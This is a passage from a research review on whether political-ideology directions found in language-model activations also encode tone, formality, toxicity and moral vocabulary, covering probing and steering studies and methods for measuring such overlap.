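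The study used election manifestos to place parties on an economic scale and a cultural scale, which covered issues such as immigration, European integration and traditional morality. Its eight collections of speeches came from five parliaments (Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), party congresses in Denmark and the Netherlands, and heads of government. Speakers from culturally conservative parties used simpler language in every collection except the Danish one, where the two scales correlated at 0.80 and were therefore hard to separate in the regression.

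The cultural differences were small. When a party was one standard deviation more conservative, the complexity of its speeches was 0.02 standard deviations lower in Germany, 0.12 lower in Spain and just over 0.2 lower among heads of government. The economic differences varied in sign. Among British MPs and among heads of government, the economic left used more complex language than the right, but the reverse was true in Spain, Sweden and the Dutch party congresses. Reading difficulty is therefore more likely to consistently contaminate a direction for cultural issues than one for economic issues.

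Changes over time were much larger than the differences between parties. Dutch party congress speeches fell from about grade 16 to grade 7 between 1945 and 2015, and Danish ones from about 14 to 9, though speeches in the British House of Commons seem to have become more complex. If the left-wing texts in a collection are older than the right-wing ones, their age could easily produce a bigger difference in style than ideology does.

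Being in government made no systematic difference to the complexity of the European speeches. But Schoonvelde and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Canadian House of Commons in which members of the governing party used more complex language than the opposition. They also cite research that found no meaningful difference in complexity between the speeches of Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, and Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent.

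Other features of style can give the opposite impression of who is more formal. *On the Grammar of Politics* (Cichocka, Bilewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that more conservative US presidents used a greater proportion of nouns in their major speeches. Formal writing typically uses many nouns, so conservatives look more formal by this marker, but someone who mistook short sentences for informality would call them less formal. The two findings can both be true, but a single formality direction would have difficulty accounting for them.

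Text length can also distort comparisons of vocabulary. Nudo and colleagues measured lexical diversity, the share of distinct words among all the words in a text. This share falls as a text gets longer, because writers start to repeat words. If the right-wing texts in a collection were shorter, they could therefore appear to have a richer vocabulary only because of their length. When Nudo and colleagues compared equal numbers of human tweets, Democrats and Republicans had similar diversity, and politically neutral users had more.

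### Moral vocabulary

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) tested moral foundations theory in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. They found that liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), while conservatives drew on all five more equally. One of their four studies compared the moral words in sermons by liberal and conservative pastors.

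Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, tried to replicate the sermon study twice in religious settings and extend it six times to politics, the media and organizations. On average, only 30% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original. The table shows the pooled correlations with conservatism, where a positive number means that conservatives used more words of that kind:

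| Foundation | Example words | Expected to use more | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, harm | liberals | 0.00 |
| Fairness | justice, cheat | liberals | −0.03 |
| Loyalty | patriot, betray | conservatives | −0.08 |
| Authority | obey, disrespect | conservatives | +0.05 |
| Purity | sacred, depravity | conservatives | +0.14 |

Conservatives used more purity and authority words, as expected, but liberals used more loyalty words. Even the largest correlation, for purity, accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

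Counting words is a crude way to measure moral concern. Researchers have to choose the words, and a broad entry such as "happ*", meant to catch "happy", also catches "happened". With a narrow list, most tweets contain no matching words. Jonathan Haidt, one of the founders of moral foundations theory, describes another problem on his website The Righteous Mind. When he looked up "authority" in the US congressional record, he found Democrats using the word without expressing respect for authority, as when they mentioned "a leading authority of Islamic culture" or authority that Congress had delegated to the government of Washington, D.C.

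*Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) uses a method that depends less on exact word matches. It represents each word as a vector, with words of similar meaning close together. To score a tweet for a concept such as authority, it averages the vectors of four chosen words ("authority", "obey", "respect" and "tradition"), averages the vectors of the words in the tweet, and takes the cosine between the two averages. A tweet can therefore score highly without containing any of the chosen words. The paper scores the positive side of each moral foundation ("loyal") separately from the negative side ("traitor"), which gives ten measures. The scores agreed well with human coders, but the method measures similarity of meaning, so a speech attacking tradition could still score highly on authority.

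In 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from January 2016 to January 2018, Wang and Inbar found that Democrats scored higher than Republicans on all ten measures, by 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations. They found the same pattern when they replaced party with DW-NOMINATE scores. This conflicts with Frimer's result for purity, where conservatives scored higher. His correlation of 0.14 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, and Wang and Inbar found a difference of comparable size in the opposite direction.

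Political power may explain part of the conflict. After Trump won the presidency in November 2016, Democrats' use of moral language rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the measure, while Republicans' rose by at most 0.22. Wang and Inbar then analysed 2.6 million congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017 and found that both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority. A classifier could detect which party is out of power, as with attack language in the Canadian parliament.

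Ideological differences in moral vocabulary also depend on the topic. Wang and Inbar cite a study of US Senate debates on abortion in which Republicans used more purity language than Democrats, as the theory would suggest, but also more fairness language. In opinion articles about stem-cell research, writers on the liberal side used more language about harm, and only those on the conservative side used purity language.

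PsyPost's *Fascinating study reveals how Trump's moral rhetoric diverges from common Republican language* reports a stark partisan divide in moral language among candidates in the 2016 and 2020 US presidential primaries. Having to win over their own party's voters may encourage candidates to use more distinctive moral language than governing does. Trump was an exception in 2016, when his use of fairness language differed from that of other Republican candidates. A correction based on the typical Republican would therefore have been wrong for the party's eventual nominee.

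### Moral language when models imitate partisans

When a language model imitates liberals and conservatives, the moral contrast between them can differ from the one between real liberals and conservatives. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. Some prompts gave no political viewpoint, and others asked for a liberal or conservative one. Classifiers scored the emotions and moral foundations in these tweets and in tweets by real liberals and conservatives. The researchers then compared the distributions to see whether a model expressed, say, anger and optimism in the same proportions as a group of people did.

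Nearly all the models differed more from either group of humans than the two groups differed from each other. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-7B-Chat wrote with much less anger and disgust and much more optimism than people did, both by default and when asked for a liberal view. They also used more language about care and loyalty, and less about harm and subversion. Asking for a conservative view shifted their writing towards negative emotions and the negative side of the moral foundations.

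This shift brought the models closer to both liberals and conservatives on Twitter, so much of the contrast may come from how cheerful the liberal text was. Either way, a mean-difference direction between the two sets of model-written tweets would probably encode a good deal of negativity. The study's models are all several generations old, and newer ones may imitate partisans differently.

### Can one correction serve every collection?

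Estimating the difference between right-wing and left-wing texts in some attribute once, then subtracting it in every new collection, increases the error wherever the difference has the opposite sign. As an invented example, suppose a correction assumes that right-wing texts are 0.3 standard deviations more toxic than left-wing texts. In a collection where they are 0.3 less toxic, subtracting 0.3 leaves a difference of −0.6, twice the original error.

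The evidence does not support such a correction for toxicity or moral vocabulary in human text. The toxicity gap between the American parties varied by year, and the association between ideology and purity language had opposite signs in Frimer's pooled data and Wang and Inbar's Twitter data.

Culturally conservative parties used simpler language, as measured by reading difficulty, in almost every collection that Schoonvelde and colleagues examined. But the difference was about 0.2 among heads of government and only 0.02 in the German parliament. Applying a correction of 0.2 to the German speeches would leave a difference of 0.18 in the opposite direction, nine times as large as the original.

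Hashemi and Macy, like He and colleagues, found that simulated conservatives sound angrier than simulated liberals in model-written text. This difference might be stable enough to predict which end of an ideology direction will sound angrier, but it isn't enough to determine how large a correction to make, since the models that Nudo and colleagues tested became more toxic when the prompt included a person's profile and past tweets.

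## What do published ideology directions pick up besides political position?

The text a model reads while researchers record its activations determines which correlates can enter an ideology direction. Kim and colleagues used prompts that differ only in a lawmaker's name. Zhang reused those prompts with other models in a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026). In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam used real tweets by members of Congress. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write opposing statements about the same news headlines.

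| Study | Text the model read | Label | Direction fitted | Main reading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 552 prompts, identical except for the name | DW-NOMINATE score | Ridge regression on each attention head | Best heads correlate with the label at 0.846 to 0.861 |
| Zhang | The same prompts | DW-NOMINATE score | Ridge regression on each attention head | Scores of lawmakers' portraits correlate with the label at 0.54 |
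| Tam | 190,491 tweets | Author's party | Logistic regression on each layer | A Republican tweet outscores a Democratic one about 94% of the time |
| Hu and colleagues | About 10,000 statements by GPT-4o | Side that GPT-4o had to take | Three methods in each of four issue areas | Logistic regression is 92% to 96% accurate, depending on the model |

### Prompts that differ only by a name

Kim and colleagues ask the model for a statement by a named US politician and start its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They record the activations at this point, before the model has written any of the statement. The 552 names cover everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), plus the president.

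The prompt's wording is the same for every lawmaker, so no lawmaker's prompt is angrier or more formal than another's. But a model may associate a lawmaker's name with a party, state, gender, level of fame or remembered quotations. It is also about to write what that person said, so its activations may already reflect the statement's tone. He et al. found that Llama 2-7B-Chat, one of the three models here, wrote with more negative emotion when asked for a conservative view of mask mandates. If the model does the same for conservative lawmakers, the ideology direction could pick up tone even though the prompts don't differ in tone.

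The best single head reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.846 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.854 in Llama 2-7B-Chat and 0.861 in Vicuna-7B. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these figures to between 0.864 and 0.885. When the researchers shuffled the scores among lawmakers, the best heads reached only about 0.15, which shows that the probes were not just fitting noise.

Party membership alone would predict DW-NOMINATE scores about as well as the probes do. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Republican has a higher score than every Democrat, which is roughly true of recent Congresses. A predictor that gave all Republicans one value and all Democrats a lower one would then have a Spearman correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the scores. The probes may also rank members correctly within each party, but only within-party correlations could show this.

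Kim and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining them, to the names of 400 American news outlets. They compared the predictions with left–right scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels rate individual articles. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Memorized DW-NOMINATE scores and formal party membership can't explain these correlations, since outlets have neither, but reputation could. A model that associates Fox News with Republicans could place it correctly, and if right-wing outlets had an angrier reputation than left-wing ones, the probes could also be picking up tone.

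The direction transferred less well to 411 parties outside the United States, where the correlation in Llama was 0.531. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but negative in some other countries. The figures for single countries are unstable because most countries have only a few parties, but the overall drop suggests that part of the direction is specific to American politics.

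The same study scored essays token by token. In an essay by Mistral, a probe scored the claim that immigration brings many benefits as liberal and the claim that it causes problems as conservative. These scores could reflect either position or tone, because the liberal passage is also the positive one. Scoring an angry passage in favour of immigration would separate the two explanations.

The probes' zero point may not carry over to essays either. Each model wrote 90 essays on nine divisive issues without political instructions, and the average scores were slightly right of zero, at about 0.05 for Llama and Vicuna and 0.14 for Mistral. Yet GPT-4o rated the models' unsteered statements on the same issues as left of centre. The essay and statement prompts differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a positive score alone isn't enough to show that an essay leans right.

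Zhang used a direction fitted to names to score pictures in Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. The scores for 550 official portraits of lawmakers correlated at 0.54 with the lawmakers' positions. The scores for pictures that lawmakers posted on Twitter, averaged for each lawmaker, correlated at 0.58. Zhang acknowledges that the model may simply have recognized some of the faces.

That explanation doesn't work for a set of 25,000 generic photographs, in which city crowds, Pride symbols and public transport tended to score as liberal, and cattle, cowboys and gas stations as conservative. Zhang treats this analysis as exploratory. A photograph of cattle doesn't express a political position, so if these patterns are typical of the whole set, the direction includes cultural associations with each side. Zhang also accepts that the direction probably mixes ideology with recognition of politicians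 and their parties.

### Tweets whose tone varies freely

Tam recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each tweet and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. The tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. Such a probe can use anything that distinguishes Republican tweets from Democratic ones, including anger, hashtags and the topics each party was discussing at the time.

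The accuracy figures are AUCs, where an AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.945 in the deepest layer. It was also 0.945 at layer 18, which Tam chose for steering. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the tweets and tests on the rest, gave 0.935 at that layer. The mean-difference direction at layer 18 reached only 0.715.

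Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. The gap alone doesn't establish that, because the probe's weight vector is also a single direction. As in the first section's illustration, the mean difference may include a property that varies a lot within each party, and a lightly penalized probe would give that property less weight. In these tweets, the property could be tone, topic, length or, because the activations come from the last token, whether the tweet ends in a link. The gap is therefore a reason to suspect that the mean-difference direction contains something besides party. The probe's direction may too, because the probe can use tone wherever tone helps to predict party.

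Cross-validation is a good test only if the test tweets are independent of the training tweets. Tam does not describe keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. Without that precaution, nearly every member would have tweets in both the training and the test data, since even a thousand members would have written about 190 each on average. For example, Senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. Tam mentions this as a tweet with no partisan signal, but a probe trained on Paul's earlier Festivus tweets could still label it Republican.

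Tam doesn't describe a split by period either, although the dataset includes dates as well as account names. The tweets cover all of Donald Trump's first term and about two years of Joe Biden's presidency. Someone could therefore train a probe on tweets from one presidency and test it on tweets from the other, as Hirst and colleagues did with the two Canadian parliaments.

Tam trained sparse autoencoders to find out what the direction contains. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Because each feature is active in only some texts, a researcher can read the texts that activate it most and guess what it represents. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. A probe trained on these features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the features preserve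 most of the information about party.

Five of the ten features with the largest weights in that probe were recognizably political. Feature 19268 responds to talk of voting rights and democracy, and Democrats wrote all thirty of the tweets that activated it most. Republicans wrote all of the top thirty tweets for feature 9036, which Tam describes as anti-administration rhetoric about the tax agency, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Both parties attack the administration when the other party is in power, so if most of those thirty tweets date from Biden's presidency, the feature may partly represent being out of power, as attack words did in Canada's question period.

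Feature 7612 is the clearest evidence in the top ten that the probe picks up tone. It responds to high-conflict rhetoric from both parties, and its top thirty tweets split 16 to 14 between them. Tam attributes its ranking to how much its activation varies, not to any consistent link with party. But a large weight means the probe's prediction changes when a tweet becomes more combative, even if every other feature stays the same.

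Such a feature could help predict party in at least two ways. One party might use more conflict language overall, even though the thirty most extreme tweets are evenly split. Or other features might respond both to a party's favourite topics and to anger, and this feature could improve the estimate of party by subtracting the anger. Tam doesn't give the sign of the weight, which would help to tell these explanations apart. The weight also belongs to the probe trained on features, so it is only indirect evidence about the direction Tam used for steering.

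### Opposing statements about the same headline

Hu and colleagues removed one difference that the tweets leave in, which is topic. They took 970 headlines from AllSides and had GPT-4o comment on each one both as a left-leaning and as a right-leaning assistant. The instructions also named a value to support. These values define the four areas:

| Area | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
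| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

In each area, they fitted directions to eight models with three methods: the mean difference, logistic regression, and the first principal component (the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most). Averaged over the areas, logistic regression was the most accurate, at 92% to 96%, compared with 64% to 92% for the mean difference and 50% to 84% for the principal component.

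The civil area had the lowest logistic-regression accuracy in all eight models. Its labels may be part of the reason. They treat liberty as the left-wing value, but the area's topics include guns and free speech, on which American conservatives often argue for liberty.

The four-way split is meant to separate different kinds of left–right disagreement. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the principal-component directions for economic equality, a left-wing value, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues describe this change as two confused concepts being disentangled. Shared vocabulary could also explain the early correlation, since "regulation" is a keyword for both equality and authority, and early layers may represent little more than wording.

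This separates one area of politics from another, not position from tone, but it does provide some evidence about tone. If left-wing statements were much angrier in all four areas, the four left-wing directions would share an anger component and correlate with one another. The researchers found only weak correlations between areas in the deeper layers, which counts against a large shared component. Each direction could still contain its own tone component.

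The study describes no step that matches the paired statements for tone, and some of its published pairs differ noticeably in tone. For a headline about a deal between two US government agencies to locate unauthorized immigrants, the left-leaning statement calls the deal concerning, while the right-leaning one calls it necessary. For a headline about Iowa removing gender identity from its civil rights code, the left-leaning statement warns of discrimination, while the right-leaning one refers approvingly to traditional values.

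In both examples, a government had done something conservatives wanted, which gave the left a reason to complain. Headlines about progressive victories would presumably give the right a reason to complain instead. The tone that such a direction picks up therefore depends on which side's victories the headlines report, even though both sides comment on every headline.

The society area includes moral vocabulary by design. Its keywords for the right-leaning side include "moral" and "religion", and those for the left-leaning side include "reason" and "scientific". Someone who argued for gay rights in religious language could therefore score further right than someone who made the same argument in secular language.

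Hu and colleagues also tested their directions on statements from other sources. The four separate directions remained accurate, while a single left–right direction fitted to all the areas together did worse. However, some test statements were based on the questionnaire from 8values, an online political quiz that also supplied the keywords for the training statements, so shared vocabulary may account for part of the accuracy.

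In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) turned each statement in English, Urdu and Punjabi versions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, into a contrasting pair. They kept a pair only if its two sides were very different, with a cosine below 0.15 between their sentence embeddings (vectors that summarize a sentence's meaning).

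This filter would probably reject "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "Taxes on the rich should fall" as too similar, although they differ almost only in stance. The pairs that pass are more likely to also differ in topic and wording, and a direction fitted to them can include those differences.

### What else changes when researchers steer

Steering a model with a direction adds everything the direction contains, so side effects in the output are evidence of what it contains. Kim and colleagues steered three models as they wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated each text's political position on a seven-point scale. On 21 of the texts, its ratings agreed with the average of ten human raters from across the political spectrum (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers steered at least 64 attention heads, steering strength correlated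 with the rated position at 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Texts on immigration and abortion shifted most reliably.

Heads that predicted well did not necessarily affect the output. In Llama, the correlation was 0.540 when only the layers before layer 22 were steered, but −0.022 when only the later ones were, even though layer 26 contains one of the model's ten most predictive heads.

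The models also wrote much longer texts on gun control and climate change when steered left than when steered right. In a separate test on the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, Llama wrote a paragraph about solidarity and workers' rights when steered left, but only one sentence, calling the strike unnecessary, when steered right.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference in length might reflect how liberals and conservatives argue. Steering might also cause the difference by damaging the text. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent, and rightward steering may start to damage the text at a lower strength than leftward steering.

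Steering can also change the reasons for a position without changing the position. Llama's texts supported the ADVANCE Act, a US law promoting nuclear energy, whether the researchers steered the model left or right. The left-steered texts emphasized equity and marginalized communities, while the right-steered texts emphasized national security and dependence on Russia and China. GPT-4o's ratings of these texts still had a correlation of 0.479 with steering strength.

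A writer's reasons are arguably part of ideology. But GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology, not just support for the law, so tone or vocabulary might also have influenced its ratings.

Zhang asked steered models to rewrite political statements neutrally and found more direct evidence that steering changes vocabulary. Strong leftward steering introduced academic phrases such as "systemic oppression", while equally strong rightward steering soon made the text incoherent. Zhang concludes that the direction is entangled with style and hard to isolate.

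The direction may also have an emotional component. Zhang used text-derived directions to steer Janus-Pro, an image-generating model, with the prompt "A politician". Leftward steering produced softer, more relaxed faces, and rightward steering produced stiffer postures and more severe expressions. The evidence is Zhang's own description of a few images, but one would expect this kind of side effect if the direction included warmth on the left or hostility on the right.

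Steering changed the models' vocabulary much more easily than their votes. When Zhang told models to answer as a liberal, they chose Biden over Trump at every steering strength. When they answered as a conservative, steering had weak and inconsistent effects, and in Llama 2 rightward steering even made a Biden vote more likely. The direction could contain a lot of style and little position. The instruction could also have fixed the answer before steering could affect it, which is one of Zhang's explanations.

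*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), an earlier conference paper, also reports that the learned directions generalized less well to simulated voting than to detecting political bias. The figures in the thesis make the bias detection result look less reliable. Steering 32 heads of Llama 2 to the left made it label the same statements as more conservative, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and the average label. In Llama 3.1, the correlation was −0.55 with 32 heads and +0.94 with 64. If the direction had a single, stable meaning in that model, steering more heads should have strengthened the effect rather than reversed it.

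When Tam steered Llama 3.1 on 150 prompts, some completions reversed their stance, some changed register (vocabulary and emotional tone), and some included invented quotations attributed to real people. Tam gives examples but doesn't count how often each change occurred.

In one example, steering changed the model's register but not its stance. When asked to complete a sentence about repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whether it was steered left or right. It quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid calling repeal reckless when steered left, and cited the opposition of medical associations when steered right.

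In one example, steering seems to have moved the model's stance the wrong way on adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea supported mostly by Democrats. When steered left, the model attributed to Barack Obama a warning that expansion would threaten democracy, and when steered right, it argued that a law creating a thirteen-member court would be constitutional.

Other completions suggest that the direction also includes each side's sources and culture. When asked about the American Dream, the model wrote about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when Tam steered it left, and about a podcast from *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, when Tam steered it right. When asked for the best places to move to, it recommended Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers about cars and home energy were similar either way, so the direction does not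 alter everything the model writes.

Ideology directions may also pick up approval. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Steering left produced an answer that challenged the idea, while steering right produced an enthusiastic answer with an exclamation mark. Under even stronger rightward steering, the answer broke down into repetitions of words such as "support", "believe" and "agree". From this example alone, the direction seems to run from disapproval to approval.

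A second prompt is evidence against that interpretation. When Mistral considered a statement supporting taxes on the rich to provide for the poor, leftward steering strengthened its positive response and rightward steering moved it towards a negative one. If the direction captured only approval, steering one way would have shifted the responses to both prompts the same way. Mistral's verdicts followed economic position across these two prompts, but two prompts are too few to measure how much approval the direction also contains.

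Some measures of steering's effects can't reveal changes in tone. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered models in five languages with mean-difference directions and measured the effect with the Political Compass Test. Answers on the test range from strongly disagree to strongly agree, so they can show a change in position but not whether the model has become ruder. The answers might also change because the model has become more likely to agree with everything.

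Nadeem and colleagues checked for side effects in the text by scoring responses for length, coherence and lexical diversity. They report a substantial reduction in bias with minimal loss of quality. But a response can become more hostile or more formal without getting worse on any of these measures.

### Which studies controlled for tone and style?

None of the four studies in the table at the start of this section adjusted its direction for sentiment, toxicity, formality or moral vocabulary, or reported how strongly its scores correlate with them. Two of the studies used prompts that differ only by a name, which holds all four properties constant in the model's input. Neither study measured these properties in the steered models' output, so the table below lists this control as "input only".

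| Study | Sentiment | Toxicity | Formality | Moral vocabulary | Closest related check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Input only | Input only | Input only | Input only | Measured the length of steered texts |
| Zhang | Input only | Input only | Input only | Input only | Described vocabulary changes in steered rewrites |
| Tam | No | No | No | No | Inspected ten features, including one for high-conflict rhetoric |
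| Hu and colleagues | No | No | No | No, and part of the label in one area | Had both sides comment on the same headlines |

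## How can the overlap between an ideology direction and its correlates be measured?

Researchers can measure overlap in four ways: the cosine between an ideology direction and a tone direction, the correlation between the two directions' scores, the correlation between ideology scores and outside ratings of tone, and the change in rated tone when the model is steered along the ideology direction. These measures can give different results, so finding little overlap on one doesn't rule out contamination.

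### The cosine between two directions

The cosine between directions w and v is w·v / (‖w‖‖v‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the earlier example, where 70% of the right-wing texts and 40% of the left-wing ones were negative, the mean-difference direction has a cosine of −0.67 with the tone axis.

Hu and colleagues used this measure to compare their directions for different areas of politics. The same calculation would work for an ideology direction and a toxicity direction fitted at the same layer.

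Whether a cosine is large depends partly on the cosines between unrelated directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size (1/√4096), so a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. But random directions are too lenient a baseline, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and even unrelated directions fitted to them may overlap along those dimensions. A fairer baseline would use directions fitted to the same texts with shuffled labels, or to a property unrelated to politics or tone.

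The measured overlap also depends on how well two estimates of the same property agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared mean-difference and logistic-regression directions for the same trait. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three cases, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model.

Changing the prompts can alter a direction much more than changing the method does. Braun fitted steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat using seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the pair of prompt types. Vectors from different prompt types were about equally effective on average, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, though often not on the same individual questions. Because two directions for the same behaviour can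 have a cosine as low as 0.07, a similarly low cosine between an ideology direction and a tone direction is weak evidence that they represent different things.

### The correlation between two sets of scores

The cosine takes no account of which texts people actually write. To do that, a researcher can score a collection of texts on both directions and correlate the scores. The result is

corr = w′Σv / √((w′Σw)(v′Σv))

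where Σ is the covariance of activations across the whole collection. (In the probe formula earlier, Σ was the covariance within each side.) If activations varied equally in every direction, this would be the same as the cosine.

In the 70/40 illustration, the true stance and tone directions have a cosine of 0, so the stance direction contains no tone. Their scores still correlate at about −0.30 because the right-wing texts in the collection are more negative. A correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a direction is contaminated.

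A direction can include tone even when its scores are uncorrelated with tone. For example, the direction u + 0.034v is the stance axis with a little positive tone added, and it scores a text as roughly s + 0.3t. In this collection, the added tone exactly cancels the existing correlation between stance and tone, so the scores are uncorrelated with tone. Yet the direction places a cheerful text 0.6 further right than an angry text from the same side.

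Comparing texts from the same side avoids both errors. Among the right-wing texts, the true stance score never varies, while the score from the mean-difference direction varies only with tone. Real texts are harder to compare because they differ in how far right they are. If the most extreme writers are also the angriest, even a score that measures only ideology will correlate with anger within one side, so the texts compared also need to be equally extreme.

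Before treating a high correlation between ideology and tone scores as evidence of shared tone, a researcher should also check how strongly the tone scores correlate with scores from many random directions. Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 192 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1. Two random directions of length 1, each with a typical weight of 1/64 on that dimension, would produce scores that correlate at about 0.9 or −0.9, even though their cosine is close to 0.

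### The correlation with outside ratings of tone

A tone direction fitted to activations can have the same faults as an ideology direction, including correlates of its own. Measurements of tone by human raters or a separate classifier are more independent, and make it possible to test an ideology direction without fitting a tone direction.

Errors in the ratings usually make the overlap look smaller than it is. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.63 with human judgements in the study by Frimer and colleagues. Suppose an ideology score correlates at 0.5 with human judgements of toxicity, and Perspective's errors are uncorrelated with the ideology score. The ideology score would then correlate with Perspective's scores at only 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.32.

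Political errors in a toxicity classifier can inflate its measured overlap with an ideology direction. A classifier that raises a text's toxicity score because the text mentions abortion will correlate with any ideology direction that responds to the same topic, even if the text is polite. Human toxicity ratings of texts on a single topic would help to distinguish this error from an ideology direction that actually responds to toxicity.

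### The change in tone under steering

Researchers could measure how steering affects tone by generating texts at several steering strengths, having raters judge the ideological position and tone of each, and comparing how quickly the two change. Raters should judge only coherent texts, since text that steering has made incoherent may seem hostile or informal for reasons unrelated to the direction.

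*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models with vectors for positive and negative valence and compares them with random vectors that are perpendicular to one another and scaled to the same length. The same comparison is useful for ideology directions. If random vectors of the same length as an ideology direction also made political texts angrier, the anger would probably be a general effect of disturbing the model.

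Steering can make an ideology direction look contaminated when it isn't. Models associate conservative views with negative emotion, as He and colleagues found when they asked models for tweets about mask mandates. A direction that changed only the model's position could therefore still make its writing angrier, because later layers would add the tone that usually goes with that position.

Steering can also miss contamination, for a mathematical reason given in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026). For small steering strengths α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. An ideology direction could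 therefore contain a tone component v₀ that would distort its scores but never appear in steered text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of fitting a vector, the mean difference and the first principal component, for five traits that included formality, politeness and sentiment. The cosine between the two vectors for a trait was between −0.54 and +0.32, but classifier scores for the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

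The lowest cosine, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions should push sentiment opposite ways, so the similar ratings may mean that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength used. Similar outputs are good evidence that two vectors are equivalent only if both outputs clearly differ from unsteered text.

### A multitrait-multimethod table

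Campbell and Fiske's matrix shows the correlations between scores and ratings in one table. The invented example below covers three traits (ideology, sentiment and toxicity), each measured by two methods (activation scores and human ratings). Higher scores and ratings mean more right-wing, more positive and more toxic. Bold marks the correlations between two measures of the same trait.

| | Ideology score | Sentiment score | Toxicity score | Ideology rating | Sentiment rating |
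|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | −0.13 | | | | |
| Toxicity score | +0.13 | −0.38 | | | |
| Ideology rating | **+0.72** | −0.14 | +0.14 | | |
| Sentiment rating | −0.14 | **+0.72** | −0.43 | −0.16 | |
| Toxicity rating | +0.14 | −0.43 | **+0.72** | +0.16 | −0.49 |

This pattern passes because the ideology score correlates well with human ratings of ideology (0.72) and much less with any measure of sentiment or toxicity. It correlates slightly with sentiment ratings (−0.14), but so do the human ratings of ideology (−0.16), because the right-wing texts in this example are a little more negative.

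Now replace only the ideology direction with one that contains a lot of tone. The texts, ratings and other directions stay the same, so only the first column of the table changes:

| Correlation of the ideology score with | Passing direction | Failing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology rating | +0.72 | +0.53 |
| Sentiment rating | −0.14 | −0.69 |
| Toxicity rating | +0.14 | +0.51 |
| Sentiment score | −0.13 | −0.61 |
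| Toxicity score | +0.13 | +0.46 |

The failing direction's scores track human ratings of sentiment more closely than those of ideology, so the 0.53 in the first row could mislead a researcher who looked only at that row.

Campbell and Fiske's rules specify which correlations should be larger, but not by how much. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) requires the same-trait correlation to exceed the different-trait correlations in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. Using absolute values of the correlations between scores and ratings, this margin is 0.58 for the passing direction and 0.16 for the failing one.

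Low correlations between different traits are weak evidence that a method separates them if same-trait correlations are also low. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two automatic methods for measuring psychological traits in text had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait. Correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper interprets this as a sign that neither method systematically confuses distinct traits, but two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern.

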